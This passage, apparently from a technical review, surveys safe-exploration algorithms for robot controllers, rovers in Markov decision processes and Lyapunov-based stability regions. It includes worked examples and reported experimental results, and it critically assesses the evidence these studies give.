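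The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole on its end. The agent tuned two gains, and both the arm and the pole had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. It spent 20 iterations on the first stage and 100 on the second. In the third stage the computer interrupted most trials, but the agent eventually found a second safe region, whose best controller was slightly better than any in the first region. The pole did not fall in any run.

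The researchers also ran expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which favours promising settings and discourages probable failures but does not forbid them. In two runs, EIC found a similarly good controller after 28 and 18 iterations, with 10 and 7 failures. It finished before GoSafe would have completed its second stage, partly because the researchers gave EIC's kernel a length scale ten times as long to speed up exploration. On this pendulum, exploring safely took more than a hundred additional trials, and the better region increased the reward only slightly. The test shows that an agent can cross a gap safely, but it is weak evidence that crossing is worth the effort.

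### GoSafeOpt: backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe's second stage divides the possible states into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm that tracks position and velocity in three directions has six state dimensions. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) argue in *GoSafeOpt* that GoSafe cannot handle that many, and their own method drops the second stage.

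GoSafeOpt instead gets its backup policies from ordinary safe trials. What happens after the system reaches a state depends only on that state and the controller, so a controller that passed through a state during a safe trial is a valid backup whenever the system reaches that state again. The computer can store every state it recorded during the trial, together with the controller. This works only for safety rules that apply at each moment, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle. It would not work for a limit on total wear, because the wear before and after a switch to the backup might each be acceptable but together exceed the limit.

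While the agent tries an uncertified controller, the computer repeatedly compares the current state x with the stored ones. With a threshold of 0, the trial may continue as long as some stored controller a, recorded at state xₐ, satisfies

ℓ(a) ≥ Lₓ·(d(x, xₐ) + D)

Here ℓ(a) is the pessimistic bound for that controller, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change with the state, and D is the farthest the system can move between two readings. If ℓ(a) is 0.5, Lₓ is 2 and D is 0.05, the system must be within 0.20 of the stored state. When no stored controller passes the check, the computer switches to the one with the largest remaining margin. The switch still comes in time because the system was within 0.20 of a stored state at the previous reading, so it is now at most 0.25 away and the remaining margin is at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.

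The ball argument applies here to states instead of settings. The agent can cross a gap between settings if at least one uncertified controller on the far side keeps the system close to states that earlier safe trials visited. Ordinary certification must then be able to reach the best controller from there, but the best controller need not pass the check at first. Sukhija and colleagues argue that these conditions often hold because good controllers tend to take the system through similar states. A controller that moves the robot in a completely new way might never pass the check.

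The agent also has to run enough safe local trials before it searches globally. In a small test with two separate safe regions and a budget of 20 trials, the agent found the better region sooner when it switched to global search after five local trials instead of ten. When it ran only one local trial before up to ten global ones, it got stuck at a poor option.

In one simulation, the agent tuned two parameters to make a Franka robot arm reach a target quickly. A grid search beforehand had shown that the safe settings form separate regions. In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, which was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best reward in the grid search. About 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe. The roughly four unsafe trials out of 4,000 occurred during local exploration, not during the search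 for new regions. In a second simulation, with four parameters, all of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe. EIC achieved similar rewards but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

The researchers then had a real arm follow a path close to a wall, tuning its stiffness in three directions. In three runs of 50 trials, the arm never hit the wall, and the agent found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt for larger parameter spaces. This controller set the stiffness in two directions to 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, the highest allowed, so stiffer settings might have been better. The hardware result suggests that interrupted trials are safe and that searching globally is useful. Sukhija and colleagues could not establish that the real arm had separate safe regions, so the evidence for crossing a gap comes from the simulation. In practice they also used a faster and more cautious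 check, which gives up the guarantee of finding the best controller but keeps the guarantee of safety.

### A walking robot

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 24 state dimensions. They used it to tune six gains, first for trotting and then for crawling, with 50 learning steps for each gait. They repeated the experiment three times without an unsafe trial. The best gains for trotting worked much less well for crawling, so the robot needed separate settings for each gait.

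Their version of GoSafeOpt includes the gait in the model, so that measurements from trotting can also be used in the search for crawling gains. In simulation, it found better crawling gains than the version that started afresh. GP-UCB, which ignores safety, broke the constraints in 4.7 per cent of its trotting trials and 8 per cent of its crawling trials, and its final trotting controller was only slightly better than GoSafeOpt's.

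The robot had no unsafe trials, even though nobody knew whether the assumptions behind the guarantee held. Widmer and colleagues note that wrong settings in the model behind the backup check can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it. If the assumed Lₓ is too high, the computer interrupts every new controller before a trial can show that it is safe, and if Lₓ is too low, the computer switches to the backup too late.

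### Certifying the far side with other data

Some systems have no backup policy. For example, once a surgeon has applied a stimulation pattern, it is too late to stop the muscle from contracting. An agent in such a system may still be able to certify a separate safe region if it has data on both regions from a similar task.

Li and colleagues fit a single Gaussian process to both tasks. Its kernel describes how strongly values are correlated across options and across tasks, so a measurement from the old task can raise the pessimistic bound for the new one. In their example, two regions were about 0.7 apart, and the new task had data from only one of them. The old task had a similar but not identical safety function. The joint model could certify the far region, which a model of the new task alone could not do. In their experiments, the agent explored several separate safe regions and needed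 fewer new measurements than existing methods. The old data need not come from safe trials, since a simulator can test dangerous settings without harm.

This approach needs correlation between tasks instead of a connected path, and the agent can check that correlation only where it has data from both tasks. Before its first trial in the far region, all its measurements for the new task come from the near region. If the tasks agree there but differ across the gap, the model may assign high confidence to the safety of an unsafe option without direct evidence. The risk is lower when an agent uses old data to speed up expansion, because it can detect a disagreement from measurements near the edge of the growing set before going much further. For a simulator, an engineer would have to judge whether it is as accurate in the far region as in the near one.

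### Allowing a few failures

If failures do little harm, an agent can cross a gap by trying unsafe options. EIC does this with no limit on the number of failures. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) sets a limit in advance. Its algorithm takes more or less risk depending on how much of this failure budget is left. In various optimisation experiments, it used its failures more efficiently than existing methods and usually lost less reward while learning.

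A failure budget replaces the requirement that every trial be safe with high probability. It doesn't require a backup policy or data from another task, but the system must survive each failure, and there is no proof that the agent will reach another region before the budget runs out. In its first run on the pendulum, EIC failed in 10 of 28 trials. At that rate, a budget of three failures would last for about eight trials on average, which may be too few to find the other region. An agent with a small budget therefore has to choose its risky trials carefully, using the model to decide which risks are worth taking. The model can estimate those risks near its measurements, but far across a gap its estimates depend almost entirely on its prior.

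## States that must be reached and left again safely

An agent that tunes a controller can switch directly between any two certified settings, but a rover has to drive to each place it wants to measure and may not be able to drive back. Researchers model problems like the rover's as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action alone. Here the certified safe set contains states instead of settings. The safety function must still be at or above the threshold h in each state, but the agent also needs a safe way to reach the state and, in most of this research, a safe way to leave it.

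### Keeping a way home

Most exploration algorithms for MDPs assume ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that physical systems are rarely ergodic. A helicopter cannot take off again after a crash, and a skier cannot get back up from a valley that has no lift.

Their definition of safety requires a chosen probability of getting home after a recall, and it applies to the agent's whole policy. A list of safe states is not enough when moves are uncertain. Suppose each visit to a state carries a 10 per cent risk of an irreversible fall, and the agent must keep at least an 80 per cent chance of getting home. Two visits leave it with an 81 per cent chance, but three leave it with 73 per cent, so whether the state is safe depends on how often the agent visits it. It is also not enough for a route home to exist.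 If the agent knows that the route runs through one of two passages but not which one, it may choose the wrong passage and get stranded.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. An explorer that ignored safety soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that explorer, one that kept a 98 per cent chance of return reduced the model's uncertainty about the terrain 2.4 times as much, and one that kept a 70 per cent chance reduced it 11 times as much. Requiring a 100 per cent chance made exploration impossible. Some caution therefore helped the rover explore, but the strictest requirements kept it from exploring most of the map.

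### Reachability and returnability

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the idea of a way home with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and that only the safety function is unknown. Repeated visits then add no risk, so the agent can work with a set of states again. A new state has to meet three conditions:

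- **Value.** SafeOpt's Lipschitz test shows that the state lies at or above the threshold.
- **Reachability.** One action leads to it from a state in the current certified set.
- **Returnability.** One action leads from it back into that set, or a longer route does so through states that all pass the value test.

If R_safe(S), R_reach(S) and R_ret(S) are the sets of states that meet each condition, given a certified set S and an accuracy ε, one step of growth produces

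R_ε(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R_ret(S)

Repeating this step from the seed set gives the reachable set for an MDP. In each round, SafeMDP chooses the expander with the widest interval, goes there by the shortest safe path and measures it. The agent must be able to travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed set, so a single state is enough if the agent can stay in it. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent visits no unsafe state and certifies the whole reachable set after a finite number of measurements.

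SafeMDP was tested on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, divided into one-square-metre cells. The rover could drive downhill, but climbing more than 25 degrees counted as unsafe, so many moves could not be safely reversed. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater that it could not have left. A version without the returnability requirement soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that kept returnability but ignored the safety threshold crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

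These results used a fixed β of 2 and a kernel that the researchers had to tune, because more cautious settings could not certify neighbouring cells on a one-metre grid. A coarse grid can therefore stop a rover from exploring further, just as it stops an agent that tunes settings.

### A ledge that ends growth

Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, one unit apart. The agent starts in A. It can move back and forth between A and B, and it can drop from B to C over a ledge too high to climb. It can also stay in any cell. The threshold is 0, L is 0.5 and the accuracy ε is 0.1.

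| Cell | True value | Lowest value inferred from the previous cell | Way in | Way back | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | seed | seed | seed | yes |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | from A | to A | yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2 | from B | none | no |

The agent can prove that C lies above the threshold, and it could stay there safely forever. But it could not return from C, so the returnability requirement excludes C and the safe set stops growing at B. More measurements, a lower L or a finer grid would not help, because the limit comes from the definition of safety and the agent is already certain that C is above the threshold. C would qualify as a seed set because the agent can stay there, so the definition lets the agent start in C but never move there from another state.

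Suppose each step in C earns a reward of 1, each step in B earns 0.1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying in C forever is then worth 10, and staying in B is worth 1. An algorithm that settles in B would still count as optimal, because C lies outside the reachable set.

Excluding C makes sense if the agent needs to keep exploring, because after the drop it could never measure anything at A or B again. The proof that SafeMDP certifies the whole reachable set relies on the agent being able to drive to any expander. An agent that only needs a good place to stay could use a weaker condition, that it can remain among safe states forever. Control theorists call a set of states with this property control invariant. C meets this condition, but the agent could not return after the drop, so it would have to decide when it had explored enough.

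Returnability can also exclude states that have a safe way back. Suppose a fourth cell, D, lies one unit beyond C and has a lift to A. The loop from A through B, C and D is safe, but D is too far from A and B to pass the value test from either. A measurement at C would certify D, but the agent may not enter C until it has certified the way back through D, so SafeMDP stalls at B.

An agent that can judge C from a distance may escape this trap. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the explorer first refused a move because it saw no way back, but it made the move after seeing more of the map from elsewhere, so its exploration had stalled only temporarily. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* finishes its repeated expansion before it checks for a way back, so it could certify the loop from A if the model's bound at C were tight enough.

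### Exploring only as far as the reward requires

SafeMDP ignores reward, which Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018) added in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*. They classify states as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and solve the planning problem twice, first treating every uncertain state as safe and then treating every one as unsafe. The agent acts on a weighted average of the two plans' values, which draws it towards uncertain states only where they could increase the reward.

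Their unsafe class includes states that pass the value test but have no certified way back, so cell C would be classed as unsafe and even the optimistic plan would not count its reward. On 100 random grids, their agent earned 77 per cent of what an agent with full knowledge would earn and explored 7.4 per cent of the states. SafeMDP earned 70 per cent and explored 10.6 per cent. The results varied widely between grids, but the difference was clearer in a test on Martian terrain, where their agent earned 36 points and SafeMDP earned 5.

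*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduced SNO-MDP, an algorithm with a proof that the agent finds nearly the best reward within the reachable set. The weighted average did not come with such a proof. Like StageOpt, SNO-MDP first expands the certified set and then pursues reward inside it. It also keeps GoOSE's two sets, one pessimistic (certified) and one optimistic, and requires reachability and returnability in both.

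Travel makes full expansion of the safe set slow. Wachi and Sui prove an upper limit on the number of time steps that includes the MDP's diameter, the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. On an open grid of 40 by 30 cells, the diameter is 68. They define the diameter over the whole environment, so a single one-way ledge makes both the diameter and the limit infinite.

SNO-MDP can end its first stage early to avoid unnecessary exploration. The agent plans over the optimistic set, assigning uncertified states the upper bound on their reward and certified states the lower bound. These rewards favour leaving the certified set as strongly as the data allow. If the best plan still leads from every certified state to another certified state, the agent stops expanding the certified set.

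For example, suppose the agent has certified only cell P, where the reward is at least 0.6 per step, and each step again counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying in P is worth at least 6. The neighbouring cell Q is uncertified and earns at most 0.5 per step, so staying there is worth at most 5 and expansion ends. If a cell beyond Q might earn 0.9 per step, the route through Q could be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so the agent continues to expand. Both safe sets require that the agent can return, so a reward at the bottom of a ledge it can't climb back up would never keep it expanding.

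This rule still assumes that every state in the optimistic set will turn out to be safe. A practical variant multiplies the value of each step by the probability that the next state is safe. If that probability is 90 per cent for Q and for the cell beyond it, the route is worth only 3.9, less than the 6 from staying in P, so the agent stops. The variant applies the 90 per cent again at every further step, even when the agent stays in the same cell. If it counted the risk only once per cell, the route would be worth 7.0, more than staying in P. The variant can therefore stop too soon, and it has no guarantee of a nearly optimal reward.

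Wachi and Sui compared the algorithms on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain. They measured each algorithm's total reward over the run as a share of what an agent that knew both functions would earn.

| Algorithm | Share of full-knowledge reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 |
| 2018 algorithm with the weighted average | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, full expansion | 0.49 |
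| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the algorithms took an unsafe action. Stopping early increased the reward by more than half, mainly because the agent spent less of the run exploring. The certified set stops growing by design here, so its final size is a poor measure of how well the algorithm works.

### A faster estimator with a fixed error

Exact Gaussian process updates slow down as data accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced Gaussian processes with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for each cell. A new measurement changes the totals only for cells within a fixed distance, the bandwidth λ, so an update takes the same time however much data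 the agent already has.

The average mixes measurements from cells whose true values differ by up to L times their distance. Its error limit therefore has two parts:

error limit = Lλ + noise term

The noise term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but Lλ does not. In their experiments, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and a noise level of 0.04. With equal weights, a 5 per cent risk of error and 1,600 cells, their formula gives the following limits:

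| Measurements within the bandwidth | Error limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| no limit | 0.08 |

To certify a neighbouring cell, the agent subtracts the error limit and another 0.08 for the distance. If its estimate equals the true value, it needs a safety margin of more than 0.16, however many measurements it takes. The safety function in the Mars test is minus the tangent of the slope, with a limit of 29 degrees. The agent therefore cannot certify a neighbour from a cell steeper than about 21.5 degrees, whereas with exact knowledge it could do so from a cell of up to about 25 degrees. The fixed error acts like an accuracy ε that the agent cannot improve.

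A smaller bandwidth would reduce the fixed error, but fewer measurements would count towards each estimate. Murali and colleagues suggest adapting the bandwidth or using a local L in future work. They prove that exploration is safe and ends in finite time, and that the reward is nearly optimal, but they don't prove how much of the reachable set the agent certifies.

The reported counts of certified states in the Mars test are 1,979 for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. However, the stated 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. Either one of the figures is wrong or the count includes something other than distinct safe cells. SNO-MDP also used early stopping, so it may have stopped expanding by design. The nearly three-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence that the new estimator prevents stalls.

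CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds to explore, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds. CoLSAFE-MDP also earned a higher average reward (0.98 compared with 0.57) and had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one. That violation suggests the Gaussian process fitted this terrain poorly, which may also explain part of the difference in reward. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands more cautiously and needs more iterations. It suits a rover with a slow computer better than one that can take only a few measurements.

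### When a move can miss its target

All these successors to Moldovan and Abbeel's method assume that each move takes the agent where it intends to go. On sand or ice, a rover may skid into a neighbouring cell. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* assumes that the agent knows the probability of each outcome and changes two of SafeMDP's conditions. For a safe return, the agent must be able to get back to the earlier certified set with probability 1 while staying in safe states. For a safe arrival, every cell where the move might end must be safe and returnable.

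To find the returnable states, the algorithm keeps each state with an action that might move the agent towards the earlier set and cannot take it outside the states still under consideration. It repeats the check on the states it kept until none drop out. In the ledge example, suppose every action in B carries a 1 per cent risk of slipping down to C. The first pass keeps B, because the agent will probably get back to A, and C is still under consideration after passing the value test. The same pass removes C, which has no way back. The second pass removes B, because the agent might slip into C. The certified set is now only A, although all three cells lie well above the threshold.

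Random motion can also make narrow passages unsafe to enter. In the paper's grid experiments, a move had a 35 per cent chance of reaching the intended cell and otherwise ended in one of the two cells beside it. In a corridor one cell wide with unsafe ground on both sides, each step forward would have a 65 per cent chance of ending in an unsafe cell. A corridor three cells wide is usable because the agent can move from either side towards the middle without risk of leaving the corridor.

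The researchers ran 80 trials in eight environments, with GoOSE as the baseline. They modified GoOSE to check the next intended cell before each move, but it still did not account for the chance of missing that cell. It reached its goal in 35 per cent of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65 per cent. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* reached the goal in every trial without entering an unsafe state. This difference shows how much the extra conditions matter when most moves miss their target, but a real rover would rarely skid so often.

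In a continuous space with normally distributed errors, a move could in principle end anywhere, so no state could pass the strict arrival test. The continuous version estimates the average safety value over the possible landing points and its uncertainty, then compares the resulting bound with the threshold. It also drops the return requirement, because tracking sets of returnable states would take too much computation. The agent could then enter cell C, but also a state from which every further move is unsafe.

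This version can also reduce β by 1 per cent whenever the agent finds nothing left to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a state that only just passes the test has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe according to the model. The results come from 425 runs per method:

| Method | Reached the goal | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
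| *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, fixed β | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.7% |

The last column roughly measures stalls, since it covers runs that ended in neither success nor harm. Reducing β removed nearly all of them but added about three unsafe runs per hundred. That increase may be acceptable for a cheap warehouse robot, but not for a rover that nobody can repair.

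The researchers found a similar trade-off when a simulated robot arm had to push its way between containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them more than 18 degrees. They treated the unknown effect of each push as random motion. When the algorithm assumed less randomness, the arm reached the far side in 45 of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in two. When it assumed slightly more, the arm never tipped a container too far, but it reached the far side in only 42 trials. The number of trials in which it did neither rose from 8 to 13.

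Moving the containers also changes which positions of the arm are safe, so the certified set can shrink during a trial even with perfect confidence bounds. A return path that was safe when the arm set out may no longer be safe when the arm needs it.

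## Growing the region where a controller is known to be stable

A rover can stand still while it works out a way back, but a drone in a gust of wind can't, so its controller has to bring it back from wherever the wind has pushed it. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its target. Engineers usually know a small part of this region from a simplified model, and a learning agent can certify more of it by measuring how the real system moves. Wide confidence bounds and coarse grids can stall this kind of growth too, and the requirement that the certified set have a particular shape adds new causes.

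### Lyapunov functions and level sets

Checking directly whether a state belongs to the region of attraction would require following the system's path from that state indefinitely. Control theorists avoid this with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive at every other state, like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. The level set V(c) contains every state where v is at most c, which corresponds to the part of the bowl up to height c.

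Let x⁺ be the state one step after x under the controller. The decrease condition is

v(x⁺) < v(x)

If this condition holds at every state in V(c) except the target, a system that starts in V(c) never leaves it and converges to the target, so the whole level set lies in the region of attraction.

The system can start from a state that passes this test and still escape. Suppose a state at height 1.5 passes and the controller moves the system down to height 1.0, but the next step takes it up to 5. The agent can therefore certify only complete level sets.

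For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice for v. In reinforcement learning, v can be the total future cost of steering the system to the target, because this cost falls with every step the system completes.

### Certifying a level set with an uncertain model

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, combined this test with a Gaussian process. An engineer supplies an approximate model, a controller and a Lyapunov function, and the Gaussian process learns how the real system differs from the model. The controller and the Lyapunov function stay fixed throughout. A year later, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the agent improve the controller as well. Each round of the 2017 method has five steps:

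1. The agent bounds the next Lyapunov value from above. If μ(x) is the predicted next state, σ(x) its standard deviation and L_v a limit on how fast v changes with distance, the bound is U(x) = v(μ(x)) + L_v·β·σ(x). Low values are safe here, so the cautious end of the interval is the upper one.
2. It tests every state on a grid. The grid error τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid state, and the correction constant L_Δ limits how fast the change v(x⁺) − v(x) can vary from one state to another. A grid state passes if U(x) < v(x) − L_Δ·τ. The extra decrease of L_Δ·τ covers the states between the grid points.
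3. It certifies the largest level set V(c) in which every grid state passes.
4. It takes a measurement inside V(c). The candidates are pairs of a state and an action for which the next value is at most c according to the upper bound, and the agent chooses the pair with the widest interval.
5. It updates the model, and then looks for a controller that would allow a larger level set.

If the intervals are valid, every level set certified in this way lies inside the true region of attraction. The action that the agent tries in the fourth step doesn't have to reduce v. It may even push the system outwards, as long as the next state is still in V(c), because the certified controller also serves as the backup policy and can bring the system back from there.

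### A worked example

A simple example has one state variable x, a target at 0 and the Lyapunov function v = |x|. This function has a kink at 0, which the 2017 theory doesn't allow, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The model predicts that each step halves the distance to the target, so the mean next state is 0.5x. The model error β·σ is 0.05 for |x| ≤ 1, where the agent has data, and rises by 1 per unit of distance beyond that. The correction constant is 2, because v(x) and v(x⁺) can each change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

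| Distance from target | Upper bound on next value | Guaranteed decrease | Grid error 0.05 (needs over 0.10) | Grid error 0.2 (needs over 0.40) | Grid error 0.25 (needs over 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | passes | fails | fails |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | passes | passes | fails |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.35 | passes | fails | fails |
| 1.6 | 1.45 | 0.15 | passes | fails | fails |
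| 1.8 | 1.75 | 0.05 | fails | fails | fails |

With a grid error of 0.05, states at distances between 0.3 and 1.7 from the target pass. With an error of 0.2, only states between 0.9 and 1.1 pass, and with 0.25 none do.

The model error sets the outer limit, so the agent can move the limit by taking measurements. If it reduces the error to 0.05 all the way out to 1.7, the limit moves from 1.7 to 3.1 on the finest of the three grids. This is ordinary growth, and a pause before the next expansion would be a plateau.

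States near the target fail for a different reason. A state 0.05 from the target can't reduce its value by 0.10, because the value can't go below zero. Even with a perfect model, a grid error of 0.05 would make every state within 0.2 of the target fail. The seed set therefore has to cover the centre. If the engineer knows that the controller is stable up to 0.3, the agent can certify everything up to 1.7. If the engineer knows this only up to 0.2, the states between 0.2 and 0.3 fail, and the agent can't certify any level set larger than the seed, even though most states beyond 0.3 pass.

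Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this in their 2017 proof by setting the initial intervals so that the seed automatically passes the decrease test. This is only a formal device at the very centre, where no state can achieve the required decrease. Safety inside the seed depends on the engineer's prior knowledge.

### Why a level set stops growing

One failing state limits the whole level set. Suppose the agent has little data around x = +0.8 and the model error there is 0.35. The guaranteed decrease is then only 0.05, so the state fails on a grid that requires 0.10. The certified set shrinks by more than half and now ends just short of 0.8 on both sides of the target, although every state from −0.8 to −1.7 still passes.

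More data would solve that problem, but a state can also fail the test when the model is perfect. For example, a pole may swing outwards for a moment before the controller brings it back. If v rises during the swing, the state fails even though it is in the region of attraction, and only a different Lyapunov function or controller can change that.

The certified set may also stop growing because the level sets do not fit the true stable region. Suppose the controller is stable on a rectangle that extends 4 units from the target in one direction and 1 unit in the other. The level sets of v = x₁² + x₂² are discs, and the largest disc in the rectangle covers about 20 per cent of its area. The level sets of v = (x₁/4)² + x₂² are ellipses, which could cover 79 per cent if this function also satisfies the decrease condition. The engineer chooses the family of shapes in advance and the agent only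 chooses the size, whereas in SafeOpt the certified set takes whatever shape the data allow.

A coarse grid can also cause a stall because it requires a larger decrease. Refining the grid in high dimensions takes as much computation as it does for SafeOpt. In the example, a grid from −2 to 2 with an error of 0.05 needs 41 states, but the same error in four dimensions requires about 672 million. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a grid that is fine only where necessary.

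The correction constant also depends on the controller. Its formula is L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the controller's output can change. If L_v and L_f are both 1, the constant is 3 for a controller with L_π = 1 and 6 for one with L_π = 4. The second controller, whose output can change more abruptly, may stabilise more states, but the agent needs a grid twice as fine to prove that it does.

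A fixed controller also limits how far the region can grow. Suppose a system moves from x to 1.2x + u at each step, where the controller's output u is −0.7x, capped at 0.2 in either direction. Beyond x = 1, the outward drift of 0.2x exceeds that cap, so the region of attraction ends there and more data can't extend it. Raising the cap to 0.5 would extend the region to x = 2.5, and no controller could do better if the motor can't deliver more than 0.5. The 2016 method stalls at the controller's limit, while the 2017 method can continue to the motor's.

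### What the exploration theorem guarantees

To judge how far their agent gets, Berkenkamp and colleagues compare it with an imaginary agent, the oracle. The oracle starts from the same seed and faces the same safety rules, but it knows the next Lyapunov value to within ε for every state and action that it may safely try, and it always finds the best permitted controller. It expands by repeating three operations:

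1. It uses the correction constant to infer which nearby pairs of state and action also achieve the required decrease.
2. It chooses the controller that gives the largest level set made up of such pairs.
3. It adds every pair in this level set from which the next state provably stays inside, since it can now try those safely too.

The result plays the same role as SafeOpt's reachable set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent never leaves the true region of attraction and, after a finite number of measurements, can safely try at least everything the oracle can. The agent never certifies more than an oracle with perfect knowledge (ε = 0) would. The 2016 paper proves a similar result for a fixed controller.

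The oracle uses the same Lyapunov function and grid as the agent, so an agent whose level sets are discs in the long rectangle would match the oracle and still leave 80 per cent of the region uncertified.

The theorem also applies to a more cautious algorithm than the one in the worked example. This algorithm certifies new states only through the correction constant, much as SafeOpt uses L. If the controller is fixed and the grid error and ε are both 0.05, a seed that ends at 0.5 has a surplus decrease of 0.10 at its edge. Dividing that surplus by the constant, 2, extends the certified set by only 0.05, half the distance to the next grid state. This algorithm needs a seed that extends to 0.8, whereas the direct test needed one that extends to 0.3. The proof also assumes that the agent can drive the system to any state in the certified set, which is often impossible in real systems.

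### The practical version and the pendulum

Finding the best controller exactly is intractable, so the 2017 experiments use an approximation. The agent adjusts a neural-network controller by gradient descent to reduce the predicted cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition, and then computes the largest level set for the new controller. If the level set has shrunk, the agent can go back to the previous controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues give up the exploration guarantee in this version because gradient descent may miss a controller that would have allowed growth.

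They also fix β at 2 so that the agent can learn from less data. The decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but a valid level set requires it to hold at all states simultaneously.

They tested the agent on balancing a simulated pendulum upright with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the first controller used too little force and was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen during learning. The certified region had grown but still lay inside the new controller's true stable region.

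In the earlier test of the fixed-controller method, Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated a pendulum that couldn't recover from angles of more than 30 degrees. The seed covered angles of up to 5 degrees on either side and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. The approximate model alone would have put unsafe states in the region. After 100 data points, the learned estimate contained none, but the grid correction kept it smaller than the true level set. The researchers note that a finer grid would have enlarged it. Both tests involve only two state variables, angle and speed, so they are weak evidence about robots with ten or twenty.

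### Learning the shape of the level sets

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, set out to fix the mismatch between level sets and the true region. They replaced the hand-picked v with

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x)

where φ is a neural network that turns a state into a list of numbers. They built the network's layers so that φ is zero only at the target. The function v is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the network has learned, and the training only has to take care of the decrease condition.

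Each round of training starts from the largest level set that currently passes the grid test. The computer draws states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates the controller from each one. A state counts as safe if its path ends in the certified set, because from there the system is certain to reach the target. Training then adjusts v to bring the safe states into the level set and keep the others out, with a penalty wherever v fails to decrease. Because the computer repeats the grid test on the new v, a badly trained network can make the certified set small but can't make the certificate wrong.

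On a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller, the learned level set covered most of the true region, more than either the ellipse of a standard quadratic function or the level set of a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial did poorly because the method for finding it can't represent the motor's torque limit, so the comparison is somewhat unfavourable to polynomials in general.

Training doesn't guarantee that the certified set will grow. Richards and colleagues point out that the network can get stuck in a local optimum and that the set can even shrink from one round to the next. This tends to happen near the target, where v is almost flat and a small change can break the decrease condition. They countered it with a heavy penalty that gives extra weight to states near the target.

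Their algorithm also needs to simulate paths from uncertified states, which a real robot couldn't safely try. They propose using a Gaussian process's average prediction for these simulations and its confidence bounds for the grid test. A wrong average prediction would then affect only the shape of the level sets, while safety would still depend on the bounds.

### Planning a way out and back

Model predictive control avoids level sets. It plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a robot with known dynamics and obstacles in unknown locations. The robot has a control-invariant home set, where it can remain forever. In the simplest case, this is a single point where it can stand still. Before the robot leaves home, it needs a complete plan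 to reach a place worth measuring and return home within a fixed time, with the pessimistic bound at or above the threshold along the whole path.

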